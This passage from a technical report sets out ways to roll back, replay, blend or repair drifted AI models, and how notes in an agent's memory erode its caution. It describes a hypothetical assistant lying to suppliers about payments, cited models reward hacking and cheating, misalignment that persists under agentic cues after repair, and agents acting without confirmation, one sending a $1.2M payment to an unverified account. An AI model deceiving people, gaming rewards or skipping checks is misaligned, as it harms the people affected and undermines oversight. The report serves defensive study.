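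A rollback reverses both. On multiple-choice questions about later events, OLMo2-7B acquired 11.8% of the answers and forgot 6.0%. Restoring the original would lose the 11.8% and bring back the 6.0%, so accuracy would fall by only 5.8 points while about 18% of the questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. For Llama 3.2 1B, on true-or-false questions, forgetting slightly exceeded acquisition, and a rollback would have cost nothing on average. (Guessing inflates both numbers when there are only two possible answers.)

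News questions test only facts, so someone has to save a test for each new skill, correction or safety fix when making the change. For example, whoever trains the assistant to refuse forged bank details should keep a few new forgeries, labelled with the date. After the rollback, the developer runs every test dated after 1 May on the restored version and lists the failures for repair. Running the same tests on the June version is also useful, because it may have forgotten some of the fixes even before the rollback.

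### Replaying the log

The usual way to recover the lost learning is replay, which means training the restored system again on recorded data from the period that was rolled back. The procedure starts well before anything goes wrong:

1. While the assistant is learning, keep a log of every training example, with its date, its place in the order and the training settings.
2. After an alarm, restore the weights and the optimizer state from a checkpoint that is older than the suspect data.
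3. Take the suspected cause out of the log.
4. Train the restored version on the rest.
5. Test it again, for drift as well as for the lost knowledge, before putting it back to work.

The optimizer is the part of the training program that calculates how far to move each weight. Common optimizers keep running averages of recent adjustments, so two copies of a model with identical weights but different averages will learn differently from the same example. A model restored from a checkpoint that contains only weights can answer questions just as it did before, but it can't resume training exactly where it stopped.

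*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows how exact a replay can be. It addresses requests to delete personal data, where an operator may want evidence of what the training program did. The log records which examples went into each small batch, the random seed, the learning rate (how large a step the optimizer takes) and the step number. Each batch takes 32 bytes plus a list of identifiers. In three test runs, this came to between 0.02% and 0.2% of the size of one checkpoint, not counting the training text. To delete an example, the program replaces it with a blank that has no effect, because closing the gap would change which examples the model sees together and so produce different weights.

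For three open models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, replaying training from the log matched a separate run without the deleted examples bit for bit. This requires a single graphics processor, fixed software and a log kept from the start. If no log was kept, nobody can reconstruct the order of training afterwards.

The assistant's developer rarely needs a bit-for-bit match, but one would help with diagnosis. Random variation between training runs can considerably change when misalignment begins, as Schreiber and Goldstein's two Qwen runs showed. If the developer replays May's training exactly, omitting only the threads about payments, and the drift doesn't appear, random variation can't explain the difference.

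A developer who suspects a particular set of records should restore a checkpoint from before the first of them. The 1 May checkpoint passed its tests, but if the assistant began learning from misleading payment threads on 10 April, restoring that checkpoint would keep three weeks of that learning.

That can mean repeating nearly everything. If *m* suspect examples lie at random among *T*, the earliest falls on average at position (*T* + 1)/(*m* + 1), so the expected share of training to repeat is about

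*m* / (*m* + 1)

Removing one suspect example means repeating half the run on average, and removing 20 means repeating 95%. When Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the examples for the largest model, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. Threads about payments turn up every working day, so replaying would save the firm's developer almost no time.

### Keeping safety training in the mix

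Training a restored model on even harmless data can weaken its refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests several ways of giving a model values early in training. Further training on 60,000 chemistry texts raised the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 safety examples from the models' earlier training brought the rate back to about 2%. The assistant's developer should likewise mix some of its original safety examples into the replay, since they make up a small part of the data and add little to the cost of training.

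The final tests have to cover a broad range of behavior, not only refusals. Kaplan cites a finding that long training on benign instructions weakened models' resistance to sycophancy. Retraining may also repair only the behavior it covers. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, a model given further safety training on chat-style prompts looked aligned in chat tests but misbehaved as an agent.

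Repairing a model's conduct may in turn remove some of its knowledge. Öncel and colleagues put two of their updated models through the later stages of training that turn a raw model into an assistant. The new knowledge survived training on example answers. Training on preferences between pairs of answers then reduced the knowledge gain in Llama 3.1 8B but increased it in OLMo2-7B. The developer should therefore run the dated questions after all the safety work.

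### What small updates forget

The June version may already have lost some of the information from May, since each weekly update can overwrite earlier ones. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this overwriting on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, compressed to four bits per weight. Compression rounds the weights, and the paper's method moves each weight only within its rounding interval, so rounding again gives back the released file. An operator can also remove an update by subtracting it.

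Liu and colleagues generated 3,000 facts and taught them to the model as six tasks of 500. In one sequence, the model trained on the new task's facts mixed with some general text. In another, half of the task material came from earlier tasks, which is called rehearsal. The figures below are the percentages of each task's facts that the model could recall. The final figures are calculated from the retention rates that Liu and colleagues report.

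| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rehearsal, when new | 54.8 | 45.8 | 34.3 | 26.2 | 21.9 | 18.2 | 33.5 |
| No rehearsal, at the end | 10.6 | 10.8 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 12.6 |
| Rehearsal, when new | 54.8 | 38.1 | 33.6 | 30.5 | 23.7 | 18.5 | 33.2 |
| Rehearsal, at the end | 46.5 | 38.4 | 32.7 | 27.9 | 21.9 | 18.5 | 31.0 |

A model that trained on all 3,000 facts together, with the same settings and random seed, recalled 61.2%.

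Rehearsal prevented nearly all the forgetting but reached only half the result of joint training. The rest of the gap comes from how little the model learned from later tasks. Without rehearsal, the model would have ended at only 33.5% even if it had forgotten nothing. Part of this decline in learning is specific to the method, because each update uses up room inside the rounding intervals. In a control run that kept the room constant, recall of the sixth task rose from 18.2% to 27.1%, recovering about a quarter of the decline.

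Training on the sequences also made the model worse at predicting text in general, with or without rehearsal. Its score on a standard test, where lower is better, rose from about 29 to about 50. All six tasks came from one generator and shared a template, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the subject matter changes, as it does at a firm.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues found that a model recalled earlier facts much better when it had trained on varied examples rather than repeated statements. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. In one condition, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement in two formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with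 answers, and consequences. At the end, the model correctly answered 1% of new questions about the first nineteen facts after training on repeated statements, and 46% after training on varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

The varied examples mainly protected facts the model already had. When O'Neill and colleagues followed one fact with ten others, the model retained 44 to 48% if the ten came as varied examples and 8 to 9% if they came as repeated statements. The form in which the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference. Repeated statements may have caused more forgetting by changing the weights more, which the experiment didn't control for.

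Even when a model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about a fact, it still assigned the correct statement a higher probability than the original model did. The median case kept 69% of the increase from training. Most of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact, so the newer lessons seem to have interfered with the older ones. O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that the lost answers were recoverable, but the drifted June version may retain more of what it learned in May than its answers suggest. The version from 1 May has none of that learning, which is a reason to keep the June weights after the rollback.

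### Retraining on the whole period together

After a rollback, the developer can train the restored version on the whole period's material at once, in random order, whereas the June version learned it in weekly portions. If the assistant learns facts as Liu and colleagues' model did, the retrained version could retain more about May than the drifted one. Their jointly trained model also started from the original release, much as a restored model would. This is an inference, because neither sequence involved a change in values or a rollback.

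The advantage may be smaller for broad training data. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model with 10 billion parameters that was trained on 300 billion tokens from one collection, then on 300 billion from another, with 5% of the old data mixed in. It did about as well as a model trained on both collections together, and each model did better on some tasks. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark built from 114 dated copies of the web, also found that neither continual training nor periodic retraining was best everywhere.

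Web data also contains some accidental rehearsal. In the collections that Öncel and colleagues used, only 30 to 40% of the web addresses were new, and the rest had been visited before. Five of their six models got better at questions about both earlier and later events. A firm's emails also repeat information, but a change of address may appear in them only once.

Joint retraining has several drawbacks. The developer must still have every record, whereas rehearsal needs only a sample of the old ones. Training takes computing time, and the firm has to make do with the 1 May version until it finishes. The resulting model is also untested. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists a fresh evaluation and safety cycle among the costs of every weight update, and describes such costs as prohibitive for many organisations.

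Random order also removes the sequence of events. If a supplier moved to Leeds on 5 May and to York on 28 May, the training data contains both addresses with nothing to show which is current. The developer has to delete the outdated entry or put dates in the text. It makes sense to turn single statements into varied examples while editing the log.

### How replay can bring the drift back

Replaying all the exchanges would probably teach the assistant to lie again, because it learned its useful habits and its lies from the same ones. Filtering out the suspected cause of the lying helps only if the suspicion is correct and the filter finds every record that contributes to it.

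No one seems to have run a controlled experiment in which a model drifts, is rolled back and has its log replayed to measure whether the drift returns. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers removed data before training a model, and from one real case.

If people know what caused a bad behavior, removing the cause can work very well. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Qwen2.5-7B had learned to cheat from examples in its initial fine-tuning, and later training reinforced the cheating. When the researchers deleted those examples and ran the same training again, cheating stayed near zero and the model still learned the task.

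A filter that matches the definition of the bad behaviour can still be too narrow. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), researchers used perfect labels to remove every successful hack from the training data, and the model still learned to hack. The remaining data included failed attempts, and correct answers that also contained an attempt. Similarly, the assistant's developer might delete every email with a false payment date but leave in hundreds that reassure a supplier without checking, some of which happened to be true. To fix this, the researchers added a monitor that catches most attempts but also raises many false alarms. For the firm, that might mean leaving out every thread that mentions payment, including some honest ones the model could have learned from.

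If nobody knows the cause, the developer can try data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. *Concept Influence* (2026) used it on datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait in every case. Training on only the top 10 to 20% could make a model much worse than training on the full dataset, so a small part of the data can cause most of the harm. But *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the most harmful examples differ between models, so a list made for one model may not apply to another.

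*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests a way to choose retraining data without identifying the fault first. Training examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, did the most to undo safety training, while examples with moderate gradients taught the task with little damage. A developer could leave out the records with the largest gradients, though these might include a rare and important correction.

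### Traits that no filter can see

Records may also carry a disposition without any visible sign of it. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data unrelated to it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, trained a "teacher" model to prefer a certain animal and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded incorrectly formatted outputs and trained a "student" on the rest. The student then named the teacher's animal more often.

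In tests, attribution was inconsistent at finding the responsible lists. On Qwen2.5-3B, removing the highest-scoring lists worked well when the animal was a dog but much less well when it was an elephant. On OLMo-3-7B, ranking whole lists had almost no effect except for the dog. Scores for individual tokens worked better. The most effective method overall compared teachers with different preferences, but a developer who doesn't know what to look for may be unable to make that comparison.

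Ordinary sentences can carry a preference as well. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student model learned a preference from a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of other text. The effect was about as large when the text contradicted the preference as when it was unrelated. For dolphins, it was 18.1 percentage points with contradictory text and 19.1 with unrelated text. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new tasks tested, but also reports a method that identified and prevented the transfer without harming task performance.

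Most evidence for subliminal transfer comes from teachers and students that started as the same model, as the June and May assistants did. If the restored version trains on emails that the June version wrote, it may pick up traits that don't show in their content. Nobody has shown this for a habit such as lying about payments, which is much more complex than a liking for dolphins. Still, the possibility is a reason to filter training data by origin. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it. The firm's developer could then exclude everything the assistant wrote after the estimated start of the drift, however harmless it looks.

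### The goblins as a case of recurrence

The closest real example is GPT-5.5's frequent use of the word "goblin", although it didn't involve a rollback. OpenAI retired the "nerdy" style that had caused the habit in March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. GPT-5.5 launched without that style, yet it used the word more than GPT-5.4 had, because its training data still contained examples of the habit.

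After finding the cause, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered the training data for creature words. Choosing the words took judgement, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Dishonesty can't be filtered out this way, because no list of words identifies it.

The developer should test for drift during the replay as well as after it. If the restored assistant trains on one week of records at a time and starts to answer questions about payments wrongly after the third week, the cause probably lies in or before that week. The developer can then go back and leave out the suspect records. The diagnostic run loses the advantage of joint training, but the developer can train on the remaining records jointly once the bad ones are gone.

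The search may also not find a single cause, since several changes can cause drift together, as they apparently did with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists planned changes to core training techniques and system prompts alongside the rollback. Cleaning the old data isn't enough if a reward caused the drift, because the same reward will keep producing more bad data. This was the case for the firm's assistant, which was rewarded when suppliers stayed silent.

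### Which records are worth replaying

A log from live use contains the drifted model's work and people's reactions to it. Some of these records are much safer to reuse than others.

| Record | What it can restore | Risk in replay |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' messages | Addresses, prices, preferred formats | Some repeat a false assurance back to the assistant |
| The assistant's replies | Working habits and shortcuts | They include the lies, and possibly hidden traits |
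| Suppliers' reactions | Which replies ended a thread | They rewarded the lies |
| Staff corrections | Fixes for particular mistakes | Some address mistakes that the restored version doesn't make |

A second weakness, even in honest feedback, is that it rates a different version's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from people's preferences, explains that developers generally assume such data works best when it is "on-policy", meaning that it rates answers from the checkpoint they are about to train or a recent predecessor. Suppliers reacted to what the June version wrote, and nobody knows how they would have responded to the different answers the restored version would write.

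For the same reason, an exact replay doesn't show what the assistant would have become without the drift. An honest assistant would have received different emails in May, including more complaints about late payments, and would have learned from them.

A cautious developer could extract the facts from suppliers' messages, have the restored version turn them into varied training examples, and check those examples against the original messages. The June version shouldn't write them, in case it passes on any value drift. For skills, the restored version can draft new replies to the old messages, and staff can grade the drafts. Grading is slow, but the firm doesn't have to cover all 4,000 exchanges. In Öncel and colleagues' experiments, models learned about as much from 6 billion carefully selected tokens as from a broader set of 40 billion. The selection still has to include facts that appear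 only once.

### Privacy and deletion

A replay log also stores other people's correspondence. Keeping it for only a short time protects those people but limits how far back the developer can recover. If the firm deletes emails after 30 days and the drift began 40 days ago, the developer cannot recover the first ten days of learning.

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also gives people a right to have their personal data deleted in certain circumstances. Suppose a supplier's employee asks the firm in June to erase an email from 10 May. The firm can easily delete the email from the log and run a replay without it, but the list of training examples may still contain an identifier that points to the employee. Abdullah X suggests replacing such identifiers with coded markers and protecting the list.

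Old checkpoints are harder to deal with, because every version saved after the assistant trained on the email may retain some influence from it, and erasing the log entry doesn't change those files. If the developer later rolls back to 20 May, any such influence will be back in use. To get weights that never trained on the email, the developer must start from a checkpoint saved before that training and replay the later training without it. Abdullah X leaves open whether the law requires this, or whether it would be enough. Either way, the developer should keep a list of deletion requests outside the checkpoints and apply it after every rollback, since a restored model predates some of those requests.

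## Removing the drift without discarding the learning

By June the building firm's assistant has learned where every supplier is based and how each one wants its orders. The developer might reasonably want to keep that version and remove only the lying, especially if the records needed for a replay are gone. Several methods attempt this, but each produces untested weights, whereas a restored checkpoint has passed its tests at least once. The developer therefore has to check what drift a repair leaves behind as well as how much learning it keeps.

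### Dropping the adapter from the suspect period

If everything the assistant has learned since March is in one adapter, removing that adapter is a full rollback. Selective removal needs several adapters, for example one for each month. If the lying comes from April's records, the developer can then remove April's adapter and keep May's.

This is a clean undo only if May's adapter didn't depend on April's. Usually it did, because April's adapter was already in place when the assistant trained on May's records. For example, suppose a single weight governs how readily the assistant reassures a supplier, and each month's training moves it halfway towards the value that best fits that month's records.

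The weight starts at 0, and each month's training moves it halfway to the value that best fits that month's records. For April that value is 10, because suppliers stopped writing after false assurances, so April's update is +5. In May the staff correct some of these replies, and the best-fitting value is 2. May's update therefore moves the weight from 5 to 3.5, a change of −1.5.

| Version | Calculation | Weight |
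|---|---|---|
| Both updates | 0 + 5 − 1.5 | 3.5 |
| April's update removed | 0 − 1.5 | −1.5 |
| May's records learned directly from the March version | 0 + 1 | 1 |

An assistant that had never seen April's records would have ended at 1. May's update combined +1 for May's own lessons with −2.5 to undo half of April's. Removing April's adapter leaves the −2.5 in place with nothing to offset, so the assistant might refuse to confirm payments that really have gone out.

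If training covers a share *η* of the distance to its target, removing the earlier update Δ₁ leaves an error of −*η*Δ₁, which is −0.5 × 5 = −2.5 in this example. In a full network, the error depends on how much April's change altered what the model learned from May's records. It should be small if the two months covered unrelated facts and large if one month corrected the other.

Experiments on real models also show that an update depends on where training starts. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of teaching Qwen3-14B about invented companies and products: training the finished assistant directly, or training the raw model behind it and then adding that update to the assistant. Both versions learned to treat the inventions as real. But the directly trained one also assigned a 53% probability to the fictional Tyrell Corporation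 being real, compared with 18% for the other and 3% for the untouched assistant. The two methods produced different models, and transferring the update did less damage here, so it isn't always the worse choice.

The developer could avoid the dependence by training each month's adapter separately from the March release and adding the adapters together. Removing April's would then leave exactly the March release plus May's adapter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in a 2023 experiment on image classifiers, this kind of addition retained 98.9% of performance for pairs of updates and 91.2% for all eight. It cautions that language models with adapters may differ. May's training also couldn't build on anything the assistant learned in April.

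Another way to make lessons separable is to keep them out of the weights. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues put task-specific lessons into the model's instructions and let the weights change more slowly. By one measure of the difference in output probabilities, their models stayed up to 70% closer to the original than models that learned only through their weights.

### Blending the old weights with the new

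Interpolation mixes the weights of two versions:

*w* = *w*_old + *a*(*w*_new − *w*_old)

This is the March version at *a* = 0, the June version at *a* = 1, and the midpoint between them at *a* = 0.5. The developer needs both checkpoints, which must have the same architecture, but no training data.

Since *a* scales good and bad changes alike, blending helps only if the drift fades sooner than the learning. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested something close to this by blending each of several adapters trained on bad medical or financial advice with a harmless adapter. With 40% of the harmless adapter in the mix, a Qwen model kept 10% of its misbehaviour on unrelated questions but 37% of its tendency to give harmful medical answers, which it had been trained to give. The narrow harm clearly outlasted the broad misbehaviour in 22 of 28 comparisons,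 and the opposite never clearly happened.

That is the wrong order for the building firm. General honesty questions could come out clean while the assistant still misreported payments.

The old checkpoint also has to be free of the drift. When Zhou and Rodolà blended two misaligned adapters, the result kept 83 to 96% of the broad misbehaviour, in whatever proportions they were mixed. Averaging the June version with a May checkpoint that had already drifted would probably remove very little of the drift.

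How well blending works also depends on how far apart the two sets of weights are. In *Task Vector Descent* (2026), a small model's mathematics score changed smoothly along the line between its original and fine-tuned weights. But between Qwen2.5 and its coding version, which had gone through far more training, every intermediate blend scored worse than both models. A year of weekly retraining might move an assistant's weights far enough to cause the same problem, so the developer should test the blends for competence before testing them for honesty.

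### Subtracting a direction

A developer can also try to isolate the unwanted behaviour and remove it. One way is to deliberately train a copy of the model to misbehave, work out how its weights changed, and subtract that change from the June version. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, compared this with other repairs on the same tests. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer questions about biomedical research, which raised its accuracy from 55.2% to 72.6% but also its rate of harmful answers from 5.0% to 12.5%. The shares below are calculated from their results.

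| Version | Accuracy | New skill kept | Harmful answers | Added harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 72.6% | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Harmful update subtracted | 57.1% | 11% | 5.8% | 89% |
| All weights blended with the original | 64.5% | 53% | 8.1% | 59% |
| Update limited to safe directions | 71.4% | 93% | 10.7% | 24% |
| Selected layers blended | 72.2% | 98% | 8.1% | 59% |
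| Original restored | 55.2% | 0% | 5.0% | 100% |

Subtraction removed nearly all the skill, which came close to a full rollback. Blending every weight removed about half of the skill and half of the drift. SafeMERGE, a method proposed by Djuhera and colleagues, gave the best result. It compares each layer's update with the difference between an aligned and an unaligned version of the model, and blends only the layers whose updates point away from safety. The direction of an update mattered much more than its size. In a test on Llama 3.1, choosing layers by the size of their updates cut accuracy in mathematics to 42.1%, compared with 78.5% when choosing by direction.

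The comparison leaves out refusals of harmless requests, which is a serious omission for a working assistant. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* that SafeMERGE raised these refusals by 11 to 19 percentage points. A simpler method, which adds a refusal direction to the activations regardless of the request, raised them by 94 points on average, so the resulting model is safe largely because it refuses almost everything.

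Chhabra and colleagues offer a more selective repair, called SPECTRA. They compute a refusal direction *r* from the earlier model by the same averaging method as for persona vectors, using harmful and harmless requests. They then change the weights of one layer so that its output *h* becomes

*h*′ = *h* + *βr*, with *β* = *α* *r* · (Π*h*)

where *α* sets the strength and Π keeps only the part of *h* that is most active on harmful requests. An ordinary request should therefore make *β* small. On a version of Gemma 2 fine-tuned for finance, harmful answers to financial requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0%, the finance score slipped from 68.0% to 66.7%, and needless refusals rose by 1.3 points. On a finance version of Llama 2 the same method barely helped, reducing harmful answers from 8.5% to 7.1%.

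The refusal direction from the earlier model worked better than the fine-tuned model's own. In a preliminary test, an automated attack succeeded 4% of the time with the earlier model's direction and 25% with the fine-tuned model's. The March weights are worth keeping for this purpose even if the firm never runs them again.

Honesty may be harder to restore than refusal, though, and refusal isn't the firm's problem. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Adding the original model's honesty direction while the damaged model answered cut the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. Yet the steered model scored between 74% and 80% on a separate honesty test, well above the original's 56.3%, so a developer who checked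 only that score would have thought the model fully repaired.

### Copying layers from the earlier model

*Beyond Learning* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to copy parts of one model into another, which the researchers suggest using for rapid rollback when an update damages a skill. Their program gives both models the same questions and records how strongly each matrix of weights responds. Where the responses differ most, it copies the better model's matrices into the worse one. Each copied matrix must have the same name and shape in both models, which is easy to satisfy with two checkpoints of one assistant.

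Copying 64 matrices from Phi-3 into Phi-3.5, a later version of the same small model, raised Phi-3.5's accuracy in mathematics from 16% to 26%. Phi-3 scored 30%. The gain was five more correct answers out of 50, at the best of several settings. The experiments didn't involve dispositions.

It is hard to know which layers to copy to restore a disposition, because the layer where a fault appears, or where a repair works, may not be the one that causes it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, weakened a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, then replaced its activations after the last layer with those of the earlier version. This restored 96.9% of the preference for starting with a refusal. Copying the last layer's weights might not work as well, because the activations at that point also contain the results of every earlier layer and nearly determine the first word.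 In the medical version of Llama 2, Chhabra and colleagues traced most of the lost refusal signal to layers before the one they repaired.

### Unlearning the behaviour

Unlearning trains the June version to stop giving the unwanted answers. A common form, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update on bad examples so that the model becomes less likely to produce them. Alongside this, normal training on good examples preserves the rest of its behavior. The developer needs examples of the assistant's lies but no old checkpoint.

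He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared unlearning with other kinds of further training in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They first taught two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. Cheating below is the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the hint but changed to the hinted wrong answer when given it. Accuracy is measured on questions without hints.

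| Version | GPT-OSS-20B: cheating | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: cheating | Qwen3-4B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
| Taught to cheat | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 56.8% | 0.6% | 39.5% |
| Training on corrected answers | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

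Gradient ascent seemed to fix Qwen3-4B, but the model had stopped cheating because it had more or less stopped answering, and it got only 0.7% of the hinted questions right. Plain training on corrected answers worked far better on both models.

Unlearned material can also return. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model had stopped producing the names of certain fictional authors. Training it on similar questions about other authors brought the names back. An assistant that learns every week constantly faces this risk. Li's team therefore simulates later training during unlearning, and penalises the return of the forgotten material without penalising ordinary learning. On average, this reduced the material's return under harmless training by 9.9 points and improved the learning of new tasks by 3.5 points. The tests concerned facts, so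 the results may not hold for habits.

Unlearning can also cause drift. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a model made to unlearn its refusals on one subject became misaligned on others. Adding examples from the affected subjects to the training largely restored its alignment.

### A short course of renewed alignment training

The developer can also leave the lies alone and train the June version on examples of good conduct. This can take very few examples. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 3.1 on 100 harmless examples, and its rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from zero to 85.7%. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Scores on general tests mostly held steady during the repair, though one version lost 10.6 points on a test of yes-or-no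 questions.

Their explanation is that the model still recognised harmful requests, but its last layers had stopped turning that recognition into a refusal. Starting its answers with "I'm sorry" cut harmful compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% without any training. But if a disposition is this easy to restore, further learning may remove it just as easily.

The assistant's case is harder, because suppliers' reactions rewarded the lying itself. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had learned from harmful examples. Training it on good ones lowered its misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8, which was better than steering its activations but left much of the misalignment in place. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) found that renewed training occasionally made a model less safe when it had been misaligned in certain ways. Renewed training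 can also erode the specialist knowledge that the developer is trying to save. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) report that safety training degrades the expertise of specialised adapters, and propose a separate network that translates an unsafe adapter into a safe one.

The choice of training examples makes a large difference. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) started with a model misaligned by bad medical advice and gave copies of it equal amounts of further training. Training on corrected medical answers left the rate of misaligned answers 12.5 points lower than training on general chat did. Corrections to different medical questions worked about as well as corrections to the original ones, so the firm could write new, honest replies about payments without finding every old lie.

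Epifano also edited the bad data before training. Deleting a quarter of the harmful answers lowered the misalignment rate only from 28.5% to 26.8%, a change too small to distinguish from noise. Replacing the same answers with correct ones lowered it to 19.5%. When the firm cleans its replay log, it should correct and keep any thread where it can establish when the payment really went out.

PEARL, the most successful method in the cheating experiment, trains a model to recover after it starts misbehaving. The developer would give the assistant the opening of a false assurance, such as "Your payment went out on", and reward it for continuing truthfully. He et al. then retrained the repaired models on the original bad data and on unrelated reasoning problems. In most settings, the misbehavior returned least in models repaired with PEARL. The exception was Qwen3-4B, where plain training on corrected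 answers was more resistant to extensive retraining on cheating. Whichever method the firm uses, it still has to stop rewarding the assistant for suppliers' silence before the assistant resumes learning.

### How a repair can hide a fault

Further training may change a model's behavior only in situations that resemble the training. The clearest example is a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models learned to cheat for reward in a realistic training process and became misaligned more broadly. After the researchers gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests. Up to 70% of it remained on tests where the models acted as agents, according to Dubiński and colleagues. A developer who tested the repair only with chat-like questions would have found no misalignment and released the model.

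Dubiński and colleagues suggest that bad training teaches a model to misbehave both in general and in response to particular cues, and that later training on good examples mostly removes the general tendency. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the instructions asked for answers as Python code, 0.41% were misaligned, compared with none for the original model. The later training clearly helped, but an assistant that misbehaved at this low rate over 250 emails a day would still do so about once a day.

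Some of the change may remain visible inside the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes another model trained on insecure code and then on correct health advice. An internal feature linked to a "toxic persona" became less active but didn't return to its original level. The internal readings described earlier are therefore worth repeating after a repair, with the March version as the baseline.

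To test the repair, the building firm's developer should give the assistant a copy of the mailbox and the payment records and let it work through threads in which a supplier is pressing for money. The developer should leave some kinds of thread out of the training, so that the test shows whether the assistant is honest in those too.

The log from the suspect period is useful for testing even if nobody intends to replay it. Dubiński and colleagues warn that people who don't know the bad data are unlikely to guess which cues bring the behaviour back. The firm can take those cues from its own threads, where it will find the suppliers' names, the forms and the wording of the suppliers' complaints. It also needs to run many tests. If a failure occurs 0.41% of the time, the firm needs about 730 independent attempts, all with the right cue, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

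Passing the tests once isn't enough, because the repaired assistant will go on learning. The developer should train a spare copy on records from a few ordinary weeks and run the tests again, much as He and colleagues did. If the copy starts lying again, the repair had only suppressed the lying.

### When to repair and when to restore

A checkpoint from before the drift may have older faults, but it can't contain a hidden habit that the model learned afterwards. Repairing the June version can't offer the same assurance, because the evidence that a repair worked always comes from tests, which might have missed the cue that triggers the habit. Full restoration is therefore the better choice when nobody knows what caused the drift, when the system can take irreversible actions, or when it behaves differently under test. It is also better when a clean checkpoint is recent enough to have kept most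 of the learning, as it usually was in Schreiber and Goldstein's short training runs.

Partial reversal makes more sense when the clean checkpoint is too old to be of much use to the firm and the records needed for a replay no longer exist. The fault should be narrow enough to test in the setting where it arose, and staff should be able to catch and correct an occasional relapse. Removing a separately trained adapter meets these conditions most easily. Blending and subtraction take little effort to try but need the same tests afterwards.

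The developer doesn't have to choose straight away. The firm can restore the 1 May version on the day of the alarm and repair a copy of the June version offline. The copy must pass the payment tests both before and after its few weeks of further learning. Until it does, the firm loses some convenience, but its suppliers don't receive more false dates because of a repair that only looked complete.

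## Detecting and undoing harmful change in an agent's memory

The building firm's assistant also keeps notes, which are easier to repair than its weights. Knowing which notes to remove is harder, because a note can make an agent behave badly without containing anything that looks harmful.

### How harmless notes can make an agent less safe

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, the user objected with a reply such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions. One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

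The researchers loaded such notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks. Each task contained a problem that the agent could have caught by asking the user or running an optional check. Without notes, the agents went ahead without doing either in less than 1% of episodes. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81% of episodes, depending on the type of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%. In one example, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. All the notes came from coding chores, yet they affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks.

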